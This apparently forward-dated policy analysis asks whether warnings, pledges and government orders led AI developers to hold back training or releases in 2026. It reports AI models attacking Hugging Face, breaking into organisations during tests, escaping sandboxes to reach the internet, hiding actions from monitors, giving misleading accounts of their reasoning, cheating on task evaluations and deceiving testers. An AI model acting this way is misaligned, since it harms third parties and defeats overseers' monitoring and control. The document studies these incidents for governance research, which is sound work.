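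COVID-19 killed far more people than any of these events, but it produced a weaker result. Governments took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. They had strengthened reporting rules after SARS but adopted no new treaty after Ebola.

The Option Space uses these cases to derive five conditions that make an agreement more likely: an existing institution with expertise, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a solution that is ready to use. It presents them as a rough map rather than a predictive model, and notes that they overlap. It chose the cases partly because people often cite them in debates about AI, and derived the conditions from those same cases, so the conditions still need to be tested on others.

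Although the 2011 Fukushima accident had the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, the IAEA already existed, and the source of the radiation was clear, the result was only a non-binding action plan, perhaps because the 1986 conventions had left less to agree on. Deep-sea mining also shows that an institution can achieve little without aligned interests. The International Seabed Authority has existed for three decades and has its own expert commission, but its members disagree about whether mining should begin, and the country that may authorise it first has not joined.

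Even if the conditions are correct, they explain when governments agree on rules after a shock, but not when a company holds back before one. Three Mile Island, for example, led to no treaty, but the American nuclear industry set up its own inspection body the same year, and operators around the world copied it after Chernobyl.

### The seven cases compared

| Actor | What waiting meant | Who warned, and with what force | What the actor did |
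|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1941 | Running out of oil or giving up its conquests | United States; very strong force | Attacked |
| Egypt, 1973 | Continued loss of Sinai and unrest at home | Israel; strong force | Attacked, with limited aims |
| South Korea, 1975–76 | Reliance on an ally that might leave | United States, with Canada; strong force | Gave up the French plant, though some research continued |
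| Joliot-Curie's group, 1939 | Possible loss of scientific credit | Szilard and colleagues; no force | Published |
| Recombinant DNA researchers, 1974–75 | A short delay shared by all rivals | Leading researchers; no formal force, but funders were involved | Waited until Asilomar |
| He Jiankui, 2018 | Loss of the chance to be first | Summit organisers and individual scientists; little force | Edited embryos in secret |
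| The Metals Company, 2025–26 | Mounting costs with no date for the rules | Seabed Authority and member states; some force, little used | Sought American permits; no commercial mining yet |

Japan and Egypt faced the strongest threats and attacked, while the biologists faced almost none and waited, so the strength of the threat alone does not explain who held back. In both cases of restraint, waiting was tolerable, either because an ally offered protection or because rivals were waiting too. This fits the deterrence condition and the game models, but seven cases could fit many other explanations. Knowing that an actor moved also makes waiting look less tolerable, and leaders who start a war have strong reasons to claim that they had no choice.

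Four clear failures out of seven also don't show how often warnings fail. These cases are famous, and a war or a secretly edited baby attracts more attention than an experiment somebody decided not to do. Pollack's call to Berg is well known only because a public moratorium followed. Other scientists may have dropped a dangerous experiment after a similar conversation and never mentioned it.

Szilard failed to persuade Joliot-Curie to withhold his fission research, but his campaign continued, and in 1940 American physicists agreed to hold back their papers on fission. The subject gradually disappeared from their journals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. If a warning persuaded an AI developer to abandon a model, outsiders might notice a similar gap in its releases, but they would struggle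 to tell whether the cause was the warning, a failed training run or a shortage of chips.

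## Appeals, outside tests and company pledges: warnings without legal force

Like Szilard, most people who warn AI developers can argue but cannot penalise anyone who ignores them. It is easier to trace what followed their warnings than what followed his, because developers announce most of their releases and publish test results with them.

### Two public appeals

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute is a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023). By September more than 30,000 people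 had signed, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023).

No major developer announced a pause. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, would not commit to one (Mollman, 2023, *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development*). Pichai thought a pause could hardly work unless governments took part.

During the six months, Google released PaLM 2, Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2. None of these was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, so they did not strictly go against the request. But in May Google said it was training a new model, Gemini, and when it presented Gemini in December, it claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most standard tests. Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company in July. In September Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, one of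 several events that led Gizmodo (2023) to compare the supposed pause to a starting gun.

In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an earlier version of the letter. We cannot credit the letter for this, because OpenAI had only just released GPT-4 and nothing suggests that it had planned to start training GPT-5 sooner.

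Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives had not stopped because they were locked in a "race to the bottom". Each laboratory would have had to stop without knowing whether the others would, which is the problem that the game models describe. Tegmark also said he had not expected the letter to halt the companies' work. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) judged that the organisers had failed to secure a pause but had made it more normal to express deep fears about AI.

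In October 2025 the institute published a second large appeal, this one with no time limit. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. They included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Two weeks later Microsoft announced a team to build what it called "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control.

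The test for restraint is hard to apply to this statement because its signatories did not object to any particular training run or launch. OpenAI's November 2026 proposal to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people comes closer to their position. But the proposal came 13 months after the statement, when OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face and Congress was discussing several bills. Either the attack or the bills could explain the proposal at least as well as the statement does.

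Some appeals now go to governments instead. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on member states to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Business Standard. Like Tegmark, he has no authority over developers, but member states do.

### What outside tests changed

An evaluator can object to a specific model and show the developer the evidence. In the spring of 2025, Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model deceived people so often when this helped it reach its goal that Apollo advised against deploying that version, even inside the company. Anthropic released a later version in May.

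The warning may have worked, but Anthropic's own tests could have been enough to bring about the improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, and that it had largely dealt with the causes. Developers also make early versions in order to improve on them, and there is no evidence that Anthropic had planned to release this one or that the launch date moved.

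Outside testing had a clearer effect on ChatGPT Agent, a system that OpenAI launched in July 2025 to carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI says that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that it made changes in response. The institute's American counterpart found two security flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed within one business day. The fixes followed directly from the testers' findings, so the cause is fairly clear. But OpenAI gave up very little to make them, so they do not count as restraint under the test, and they do not show that a developer would agree to wait three months.

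METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the summer of 2026, produced a less useful warning. METR estimates the longest task a model can complete in half its attempts, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted the model's shortcuts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It is worrying that a model cheats often enough to make such a difference. But with two figures so far apart, a developer would struggle to say how close the model is to a dangerous level.

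OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners for about two weeks, until 9 July, the date of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). But OpenAI attributes the limit to the US government's request in June, so it is better evidence for the influence of a warning with force than for the influence of METR's warning.

One prominent warning about GPT-6 Astra came too late to affect its launch date. On 3 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* that a method OpenAI had used to make Astra more efficient could make future agents harder to monitor. OpenAI began to roll out the model the same day. Six days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of earlier failures and had made Astra harder to audit (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). If those reports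 are right, evaluators have a further problem, because they depend on the developer for access, and a developer that dislikes their findings can give them less access next time.

### Promises to act on bad results

Evaluators would have more influence if developers had to decide in advance what to do about a bad result. If-then commitments are meant to achieve this. A company promises that if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability, it will apply certain safeguards or else pause. Anthropic adopted an early version in September 2023 as its Responsible Scaling Policy. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish thresholds of this kind. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

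The best measurement of whether companies keep such promises covers an older set, made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest score, 83%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well without disclosing it would also have scored zero, so actual compliance may be better. But most of these promises concerned testing, security and research, and a company could keep them all without delaying a model.

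There is less evidence on the Seoul promises. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, which found that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks in 2025 but that outside assessments of compliance were still limited. Gallagher writes from the perspective of the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, and describes three cases in which a company's own rules seemed to stand in the way of a release.

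| Company | Its rule | What it released | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | No deployment of a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a certain honesty test | Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025), with a score of 71.9% | The limit did not apply to a model designed for coding |
| OpenAI | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour once a model rates "High" in cybersecurity | GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026), its first model with that rating | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule covered only models that can also act alone for long periods |
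| Google | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | An updated Deep Think (February 2026), with 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1% | The older model's evaluations applied, and further ones had confirmed that the update was safe |

Each company accepted that it had a rule but decided that the rule did not cover the new model or had already been met. That may sometimes be correct. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed its full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy. However, Gallagher points out that OpenAI also says it has no robust way to measure such autonomy, and two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, considered the wording unambiguous. No independent body could settle the matter before the launch.

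#### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which dropped the earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for changing it. He said the old version created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because any other finding could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

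His argument applies to any pledge that a company enforces against itself. Suppose tests leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means safeguards that cost the company 5, the company has a slight incentive to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. If crossing it means a pause that costs 200, the incentive is 40 times as strong on the same evidence. A stricter pledge can therefore make the company's own test results less trustworthy. Dropping the pause removes that incentive, but so would letting an outsider decide whether the model has crossed the threshold.

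Critics had expected the change. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate commitments that reduced their returns. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had already kept its detailed promises outside the scope of California's SB 53. To comply with that law, it wrote a separate and much thinner document with risk tiers that carried no binding safeguards. But Gallagher also thinks the old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic, which is close to Kaplan's argument.

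Both sides have a point. Gan's model suggests that a developer slowing down alone achieves something, but much less than a common rule would. However, a pledge that lapses whenever a rival is close will bind a company mainly when it has little to lose by waiting. Nine months after giving up the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Its behaviour seems to depend more on what its leaders think at the time than on whether they have promised to stop.

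### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 gives a large developer's published framework some legal force by requiring the developer to follow it. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking the law at least three times that year by not following its framework.

The dispute is about OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May. It covers four kinds of risk: cyber offence, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three tiers for each risk, with different precautions for each tier. According to the complaint, OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, the full release in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.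 It assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that document does not cover loss of control.

OpenAI replied that it was confident that it was in compliance. It describes the newer framework as an explanation of how its existing practices fit legal requirements, and the older Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. This explains why the company tested its models under the Preparedness Framework, but it does less to answer the complaint that the tiers were missing. Forlini found it unclear why OpenAI had not published them.

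The complaint came after these three releases, so it could not have held them back. It could still influence the next one, but the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For three violations, OpenAI would pay at most $3 million, about 0.0004% of the $730 billion valuation that Gallagher gives. Even a certain penalty of that size would not persuade the company to postpone a major model. It might get the company to publish a few pages of risk ratings, which would cost far less than a delay.

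California did sue OpenAI on 16 November, but over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. There is no sign that the suit resulted from the Midas Project's complaint. The state relies on its unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit could matter more to OpenAI because the state is asking for court orders as well as money. An OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI had broken California law.

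### Warnings from staff

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic after three years there and at OpenAI. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

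Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Someone who only wanted attention could have waited two months and kept the shares, so by Fearon's standard, giving them up was a more credible signal than signing a letter. But Coxon also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, and was worried that it might as the pressure grew.

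Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon in his reply but did not resign. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. People in his position already believe the warning, so repeating it will hardly change what they do. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said that researchers carry on because they think a competitor will move faster if they stop. As in the game models, evidence that the competitor had also stopped might do more to change their minds.

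Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his first essay calling for slower development. Coxon may have influenced him, but he may instead have been responding to the serious security incidents that both companies had disclosed that summer. Employees have also issued a joint warning, the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which makes it even harder to isolate any one person's influence.

In November the doubts concerned specific but unnamed models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. In tests the models had become difficult or even impossible to control, and some had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought these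 problems could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell how many employees share these views or which models they mean.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model. If this is the delay Amodei described six days later, Anthropic had decided on it before the article appeared, so the article did not cause it. The employees' worries may have contributed, since they could have raised them internally long before anyone spoke to a journalist. But there is no public record of what they told their managers or when, so the case does not meet the test.

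The article also reached members of Congress, who have more power over the companies. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put off action until next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Neither lawmaker can stop a training run alone, but employees who testify could give Congress evidence that outside scientists do not have.

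Mills reports that one response under discussion is to keep the most capable models inside the companies and give customers only limited access through particular products. This would address the warning about release, but the companies could still use the models to build their successors, and outside evaluators might have fewer chances to find out what the models can do. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which the Hugging Face breach had already shown.

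## What held back training and releases in 2026: government action and companies' own pauses

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back in 2026, sometimes for months. They delayed launches, stopped training runs and suspended tests, and in June Anthropic withdrew two models that customers were already using. The table lists these holds in order, with the reasons and losses the companies reported. Some holds concern pretraining, and others concern reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

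| Company and what it held back | When | Stated reason | Outside pressure at the time | Stated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Claude Mythos Preview | February to June; selected partners had access from April | Hacking capabilities too strong for a broad release | None cited | "A significant chunk" of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic: all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July; some American organisations regained Mythos 5 from 26 June | Compliance with an export control directive | The directive | Disruption to customers, no figure |
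| OpenAI: general release of GPT-5.6 | About two weeks, to 9 July | A request from the US government | The request, and the order against Anthropic | No figure |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | The attack on Hugging Face; signs that its Astra model had critical cyber capabilities | Publicity about the attack; a House bill on emergency shutdowns | "Great cost and delays" from the new security standards |
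| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | The same | The same |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations, riskier training environments and new product features | Several weeks, announced on 31 August | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests | Publicity about both companies' breaches | About 150 engineers moved to other work |
| OpenAI: full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra | From September, no end date | Critical cyber capabilities | The same, plus calls for regulation | No figure |
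| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model had gained access to the internet | Reports about its agents on US government sites; a federal investigation | "A real competitive cost" |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Halted by 28 September, no end date | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The same | No figure |
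| Anthropic: pretraining of its next frontier model | November to January or later | Security of the model weights; alignment | Bills in Congress; a resignation and a staff letter | A "very substantial" delay; possible loss of revenue |
| Anthropic: use of new frontier models in research on more capable ones | 14 days after training each model | Time to study the model | The same | No figure |
| Anthropic: general release of some newer models | Until it is better at detecting misuse | Risk of misuse | The same | No figure |

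None of these holds stopped all of a company's work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping, despite the summer's measures at both.

### Orders and requests from the government

The June order against Anthropic had the clearest effect of any outside pressure during the year. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company suspended customers' access to Claude Fable 5 to comply with an export control directive it received on 12 June. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, in a letter to the company dated 30 June, as News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export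 Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports. Anthropic began to restore access the next day. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the administration imposed export controls on a leading developer "with little to no justification", referring to Anthropic without naming it.

Anthropic went further than the directive required. The government demanded a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use the models inside or outside the United States. It did not order a general shutdown, as CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. Anthropic cut off everyone to make sure it complied, presumably because it could not tell which users were American. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to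 consider whether they need controls that check nationality.

The warning behind the order came from another company. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the government said a trusted partner had found a way round Fable's safeguards, and that CNN learned the partner was Amazon. Amazon had no legal power to take Anthropic's model off the market, but the Commerce Department could restrict it. Anthropic obeyed the order but never accepted that the finding justified it. It said that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, that other public models could find them too, and that the same standard would essentially halt all new launches in the industry. In the deterrence condition, the order made the expected penalty (q × C) very large but did not change Anthropic's opinion of the danger.

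This case passes the five-part test for restraint. The order came before the suspension, Fable 5 was already on sale, customers lost it for almost three weeks, Anthropic gave no other reason, and the suspension lasted until the government withdrew the order. But an order leaves a company much less choice than a warning does, and there is no reason to think Anthropic would have suspended the model if Amazon had merely complained.

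It is harder to say what the 18 days achieved. Gold reports that Anthropic worked with the government to address risks that neither disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic improved the safeguards or the department accepted the company's view. Investors complained that the freeze gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out*. A separate dispute between the government and Anthropic may have made officials quicker to act on Amazon's report. In March Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled the company a supply chain risk, a term that officials usually reserve for firms tied to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had sued.

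Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House task force on superintelligence, has said that the government will likely use export controls again against a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. Cato objects that no statute or published threshold defines a failure to cooperate. The lack of a definition also makes the threat less effective as a safety measure. If the penalty depends on a company's relations with officials, the company can lower its risk of being penalized by staying on good terms with them, without making its models safer.

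Cato adds that a company cannot challenge such an order in court, because the executive need not publish its reasons. That is probably too strong, since a federal judge paused Hegseth's designation, though an appeals court refused to suspend it in a parallel case. But lawsuits are slow, and an order may end before a court rules, as the controls on Fable 5 ended within three weeks.

OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 is the second-strongest evidence, after the Anthropic case, that government pressure works. OpenAI did as the White House asked but said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", so it apparently would have preferred a wider launch. However, it might have started with a small group of customers anyway, since it argued in July that tests before release never perfectly match real use and that developers should therefore combine them with limited,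 monitored deployment. That group probably would not have needed the government's approval.

Investigations put pressure on developers more slowly. Cato cites reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating OpenAI over the loss of control that led to the attack on Hugging Face. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters a wider investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. If so, the attack cannot have been its original cause. An investigation may end in a penalty, but it does not stop a training run in the meantime. OpenAI's August account of its pauses does not mention the FTC. The FTC also plans to pursue companies if it considers ideological bias in their models a deceptive practice, so a developer under investigation may worry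 as much about its models' politics as about their security.

### Holds that followed an accident

An outsider discovered the accident that led to OpenAI's summer pauses. Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its data systems in July, and about a week later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then decided for each remaining piece of work whether that work could safely resume.

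OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune (2026) reported in August that smaller training runs, evaluations and work on customer products continued. The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI also cited Astra, then an unreleased model, as a separate reason for slowing down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. It then required its strictest security for all work on the model, and a significant number of tasks stopped until they met the new standard. A notice republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office quotes the company as saying it "cannot rule out" the critical level. OpenAI therefore acted on preliminary evidence, whereas in the cases Gallagher describes,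 companies read their own rules narrowly and went ahead. OpenAI released Astra in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities.

The two-week pause may have held back OpenAI's work less than a permanent safeguard does. The company now monitors its most capable models during training and evaluation, and estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. With a fixed supply of processors, it can therefore do only about 83% as much of that work (100/1.2). Over a year, the 17% loss is equivalent to stopping the work for two months. The estimate varies a great deal between tasks, and unmonitored work is unaffected.

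These pauses do not count as restraint by an outside warning, because the accident and the findings about Astra are enough to explain them. OpenAI says it imposed the first restrictions immediately after the incident. If so, the AI Kill Switch Act cannot explain them, because the bill came two days after the public disclosure, though it could have influenced how long the later pauses lasted. Hugging Face's part is harder to classify. It reported harm that had already happened rather than warning that a planned step was dangerous, but without Hugging Face, OpenAI might have learnt about the attack much later.

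Anthropic also paused some of its work in August. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. According to Axios, it also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, gave its pretraining researchers safeguard work, and paused development of new product features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

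Moving so many engineers is a real sacrifice, and the breaches are enough to explain it. But Anthropic announced the results of its review nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. If OpenAI's accident prompted the review, outside events contributed to the hold, although nobody had warned Anthropic about a particular plan.

#### The September pause

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, according to a statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company did not announce this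 until 23 October, so for three weeks outsiders could have wrongly believed that the pause was still in effect.

OpenAI used the pause to let teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some reached the live internet, and the company repaired the flaws they had used. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported further weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Most of the evidence that OpenAI had dealt with the danger before it resumed therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

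Accounts of the cause also differ. The Associated Press tied the pause to earlier incidents on US government websites, where OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks. The Russian outlet The Insider adds that the agents had found developers' access keys on the Education Department's site. These incidents became public around 25 September. If the pause began on 20 September, the publicity cannot have caused it, but OpenAI probably knew about the incidents earlier.

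A shortage of computing power also makes the "real competitive cost" of the pause harder to estimate. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September demand for Astra was so high that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in this position loses less by pausing internal work, because it may be able to use some of the processors to serve customers. The shortage does not explain why the pause began on the day of the escape or ended after the repairs.

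#### The release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, and that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case meets more of the test than most of the year's voluntary holds, because OpenAI had a plan with an approximate date and giving up a flagship release is probably expensive, although the company gave no figure. However, the known warnings came from inside the company.

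There was so much outside pressure that month that we cannot rule out an effect. Training had stopped eight days before, senators were asking questions, and on the day of the report the evaluator Transluce described attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce did not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI, but said the tactics matched earlier activity by the company's agents. The internal test results would probably have been reason enough to delay. The scrutiny may have helped the researchers win the argument, or it may have made no difference.

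An accident does not always lead to a visible pause. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Google then rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It may have tightened its tests without saying so. However, Google's accident stayed out of the news for months, while OpenAI had to explain an attack that its victim had already made public. Part of what looks like a response to an accident may therefore be a response to publicity. Outsiders can't separate the two in OpenAI's case because the attack and the publicity came so close together.

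### Anthropic's holds without an accident

Anthropic's longest hold of the year began without an accident or a government order, because the company judged Claude Mythos Preview's hacking capabilities too powerful for a broad release. In April, under Project Glasswing, it gave the model to a select group of companies so that they could strengthen their defences. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, reports that Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and probably lost much of its lead. The hold ended with Fable 5, a version of the model with extra guardrails for public use. The government's directive followed within days, so officials and the company evidently disagreed about whether those guardrails were good enough.

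Anthropic cited no outside warning for this decision, so the case can't be used to judge whether warnings work. It does show that a frontier developer can tolerate waiting several months when its own tests worry it. Waiting was also easier because the partners were using the model in the meantime.

Anthropic's prospectus, as well as Amodei's essay, documents the delay of the next pretraining run. In the prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company had already told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month. Tech Trenches, a sceptical newsletter, points this out and believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk and the company disclosed the delay before the run was due to begin in November. However, the original date comes from Anthropic, and nobody outside the company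 will see when the run starts.

The prospectus also narrows down the possible causes. Guterres's appeal and Mills's article both date from late November, so they cannot have prompted a decision that Anthropic had taken by 26 October. The company's own breaches, Coxon's resignation and the staff letter on pacing all came early enough to have influenced it. Amodei's statement that no incident lay behind the delay rules out a sudden emergency, but not lessons from the summer. The prospectus mentioned protecting the model's weights from theft as a reason, and the essay added alignment. On this evidence, the effect of outside warnings is "not shown".

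The 14-day wait restricts internal use, which most laws don't cover, but it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic itself decides what qualifies. The exemption is sensible but its limits are hard to enforce, because some research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

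The scope of the hold on new releases is also unclear. Freedom Bunker describes it as a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic is better at flagging misuse, while Tech Trenches refers only to some newer models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, so the hold may have begun after that or may apply only to stronger models. In either case, customers could still buy the existing models.

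### Caution or marketing

Some critics think Anthropic's talk of slowing down is advertising. As early as June, when the company discussed slowing down as an option, the AI researcher Gary Marcus called this a "cost-free piece of rhetoric" in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development* and said it was perfectly timed for the company's stock market listing. Anthropic had announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed a draft prospectus.

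Tech Trenches makes the more detailed case against the later delay, arguing that only Anthropic knows the dates and that it alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay and Fable 5.2 ten days before the listing. The newsletter concludes that everything Anthropic planned to sell that quarter came out on schedule.

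Marketing is a plausible motive for the delay, given the sums involved, but the timing makes it less likely. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, so a reputation for caution that increased the share price by only 1% would have added about $0.8 billion. But the essay announcing the delay appeared 11 days after the listing, too late to affect those proceeds. Before the listing, the company included the delay among its risk factors, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A company using the delay to sell shares would more likely have announced it proudly in October. Amodei's September essay fits the marketing theory better because it came before the listing.

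The jump in the share price on 30 November is also weaker evidence than it looks. The shares were up about 7% in the morning and closed 15.9% higher, so more than half of the rise came later in the day. The index compiler MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. Tech Trenches admits it cannot say how much of the rise was due to the essay. The prospectus, which mentioned the delay, had also been public for a month.

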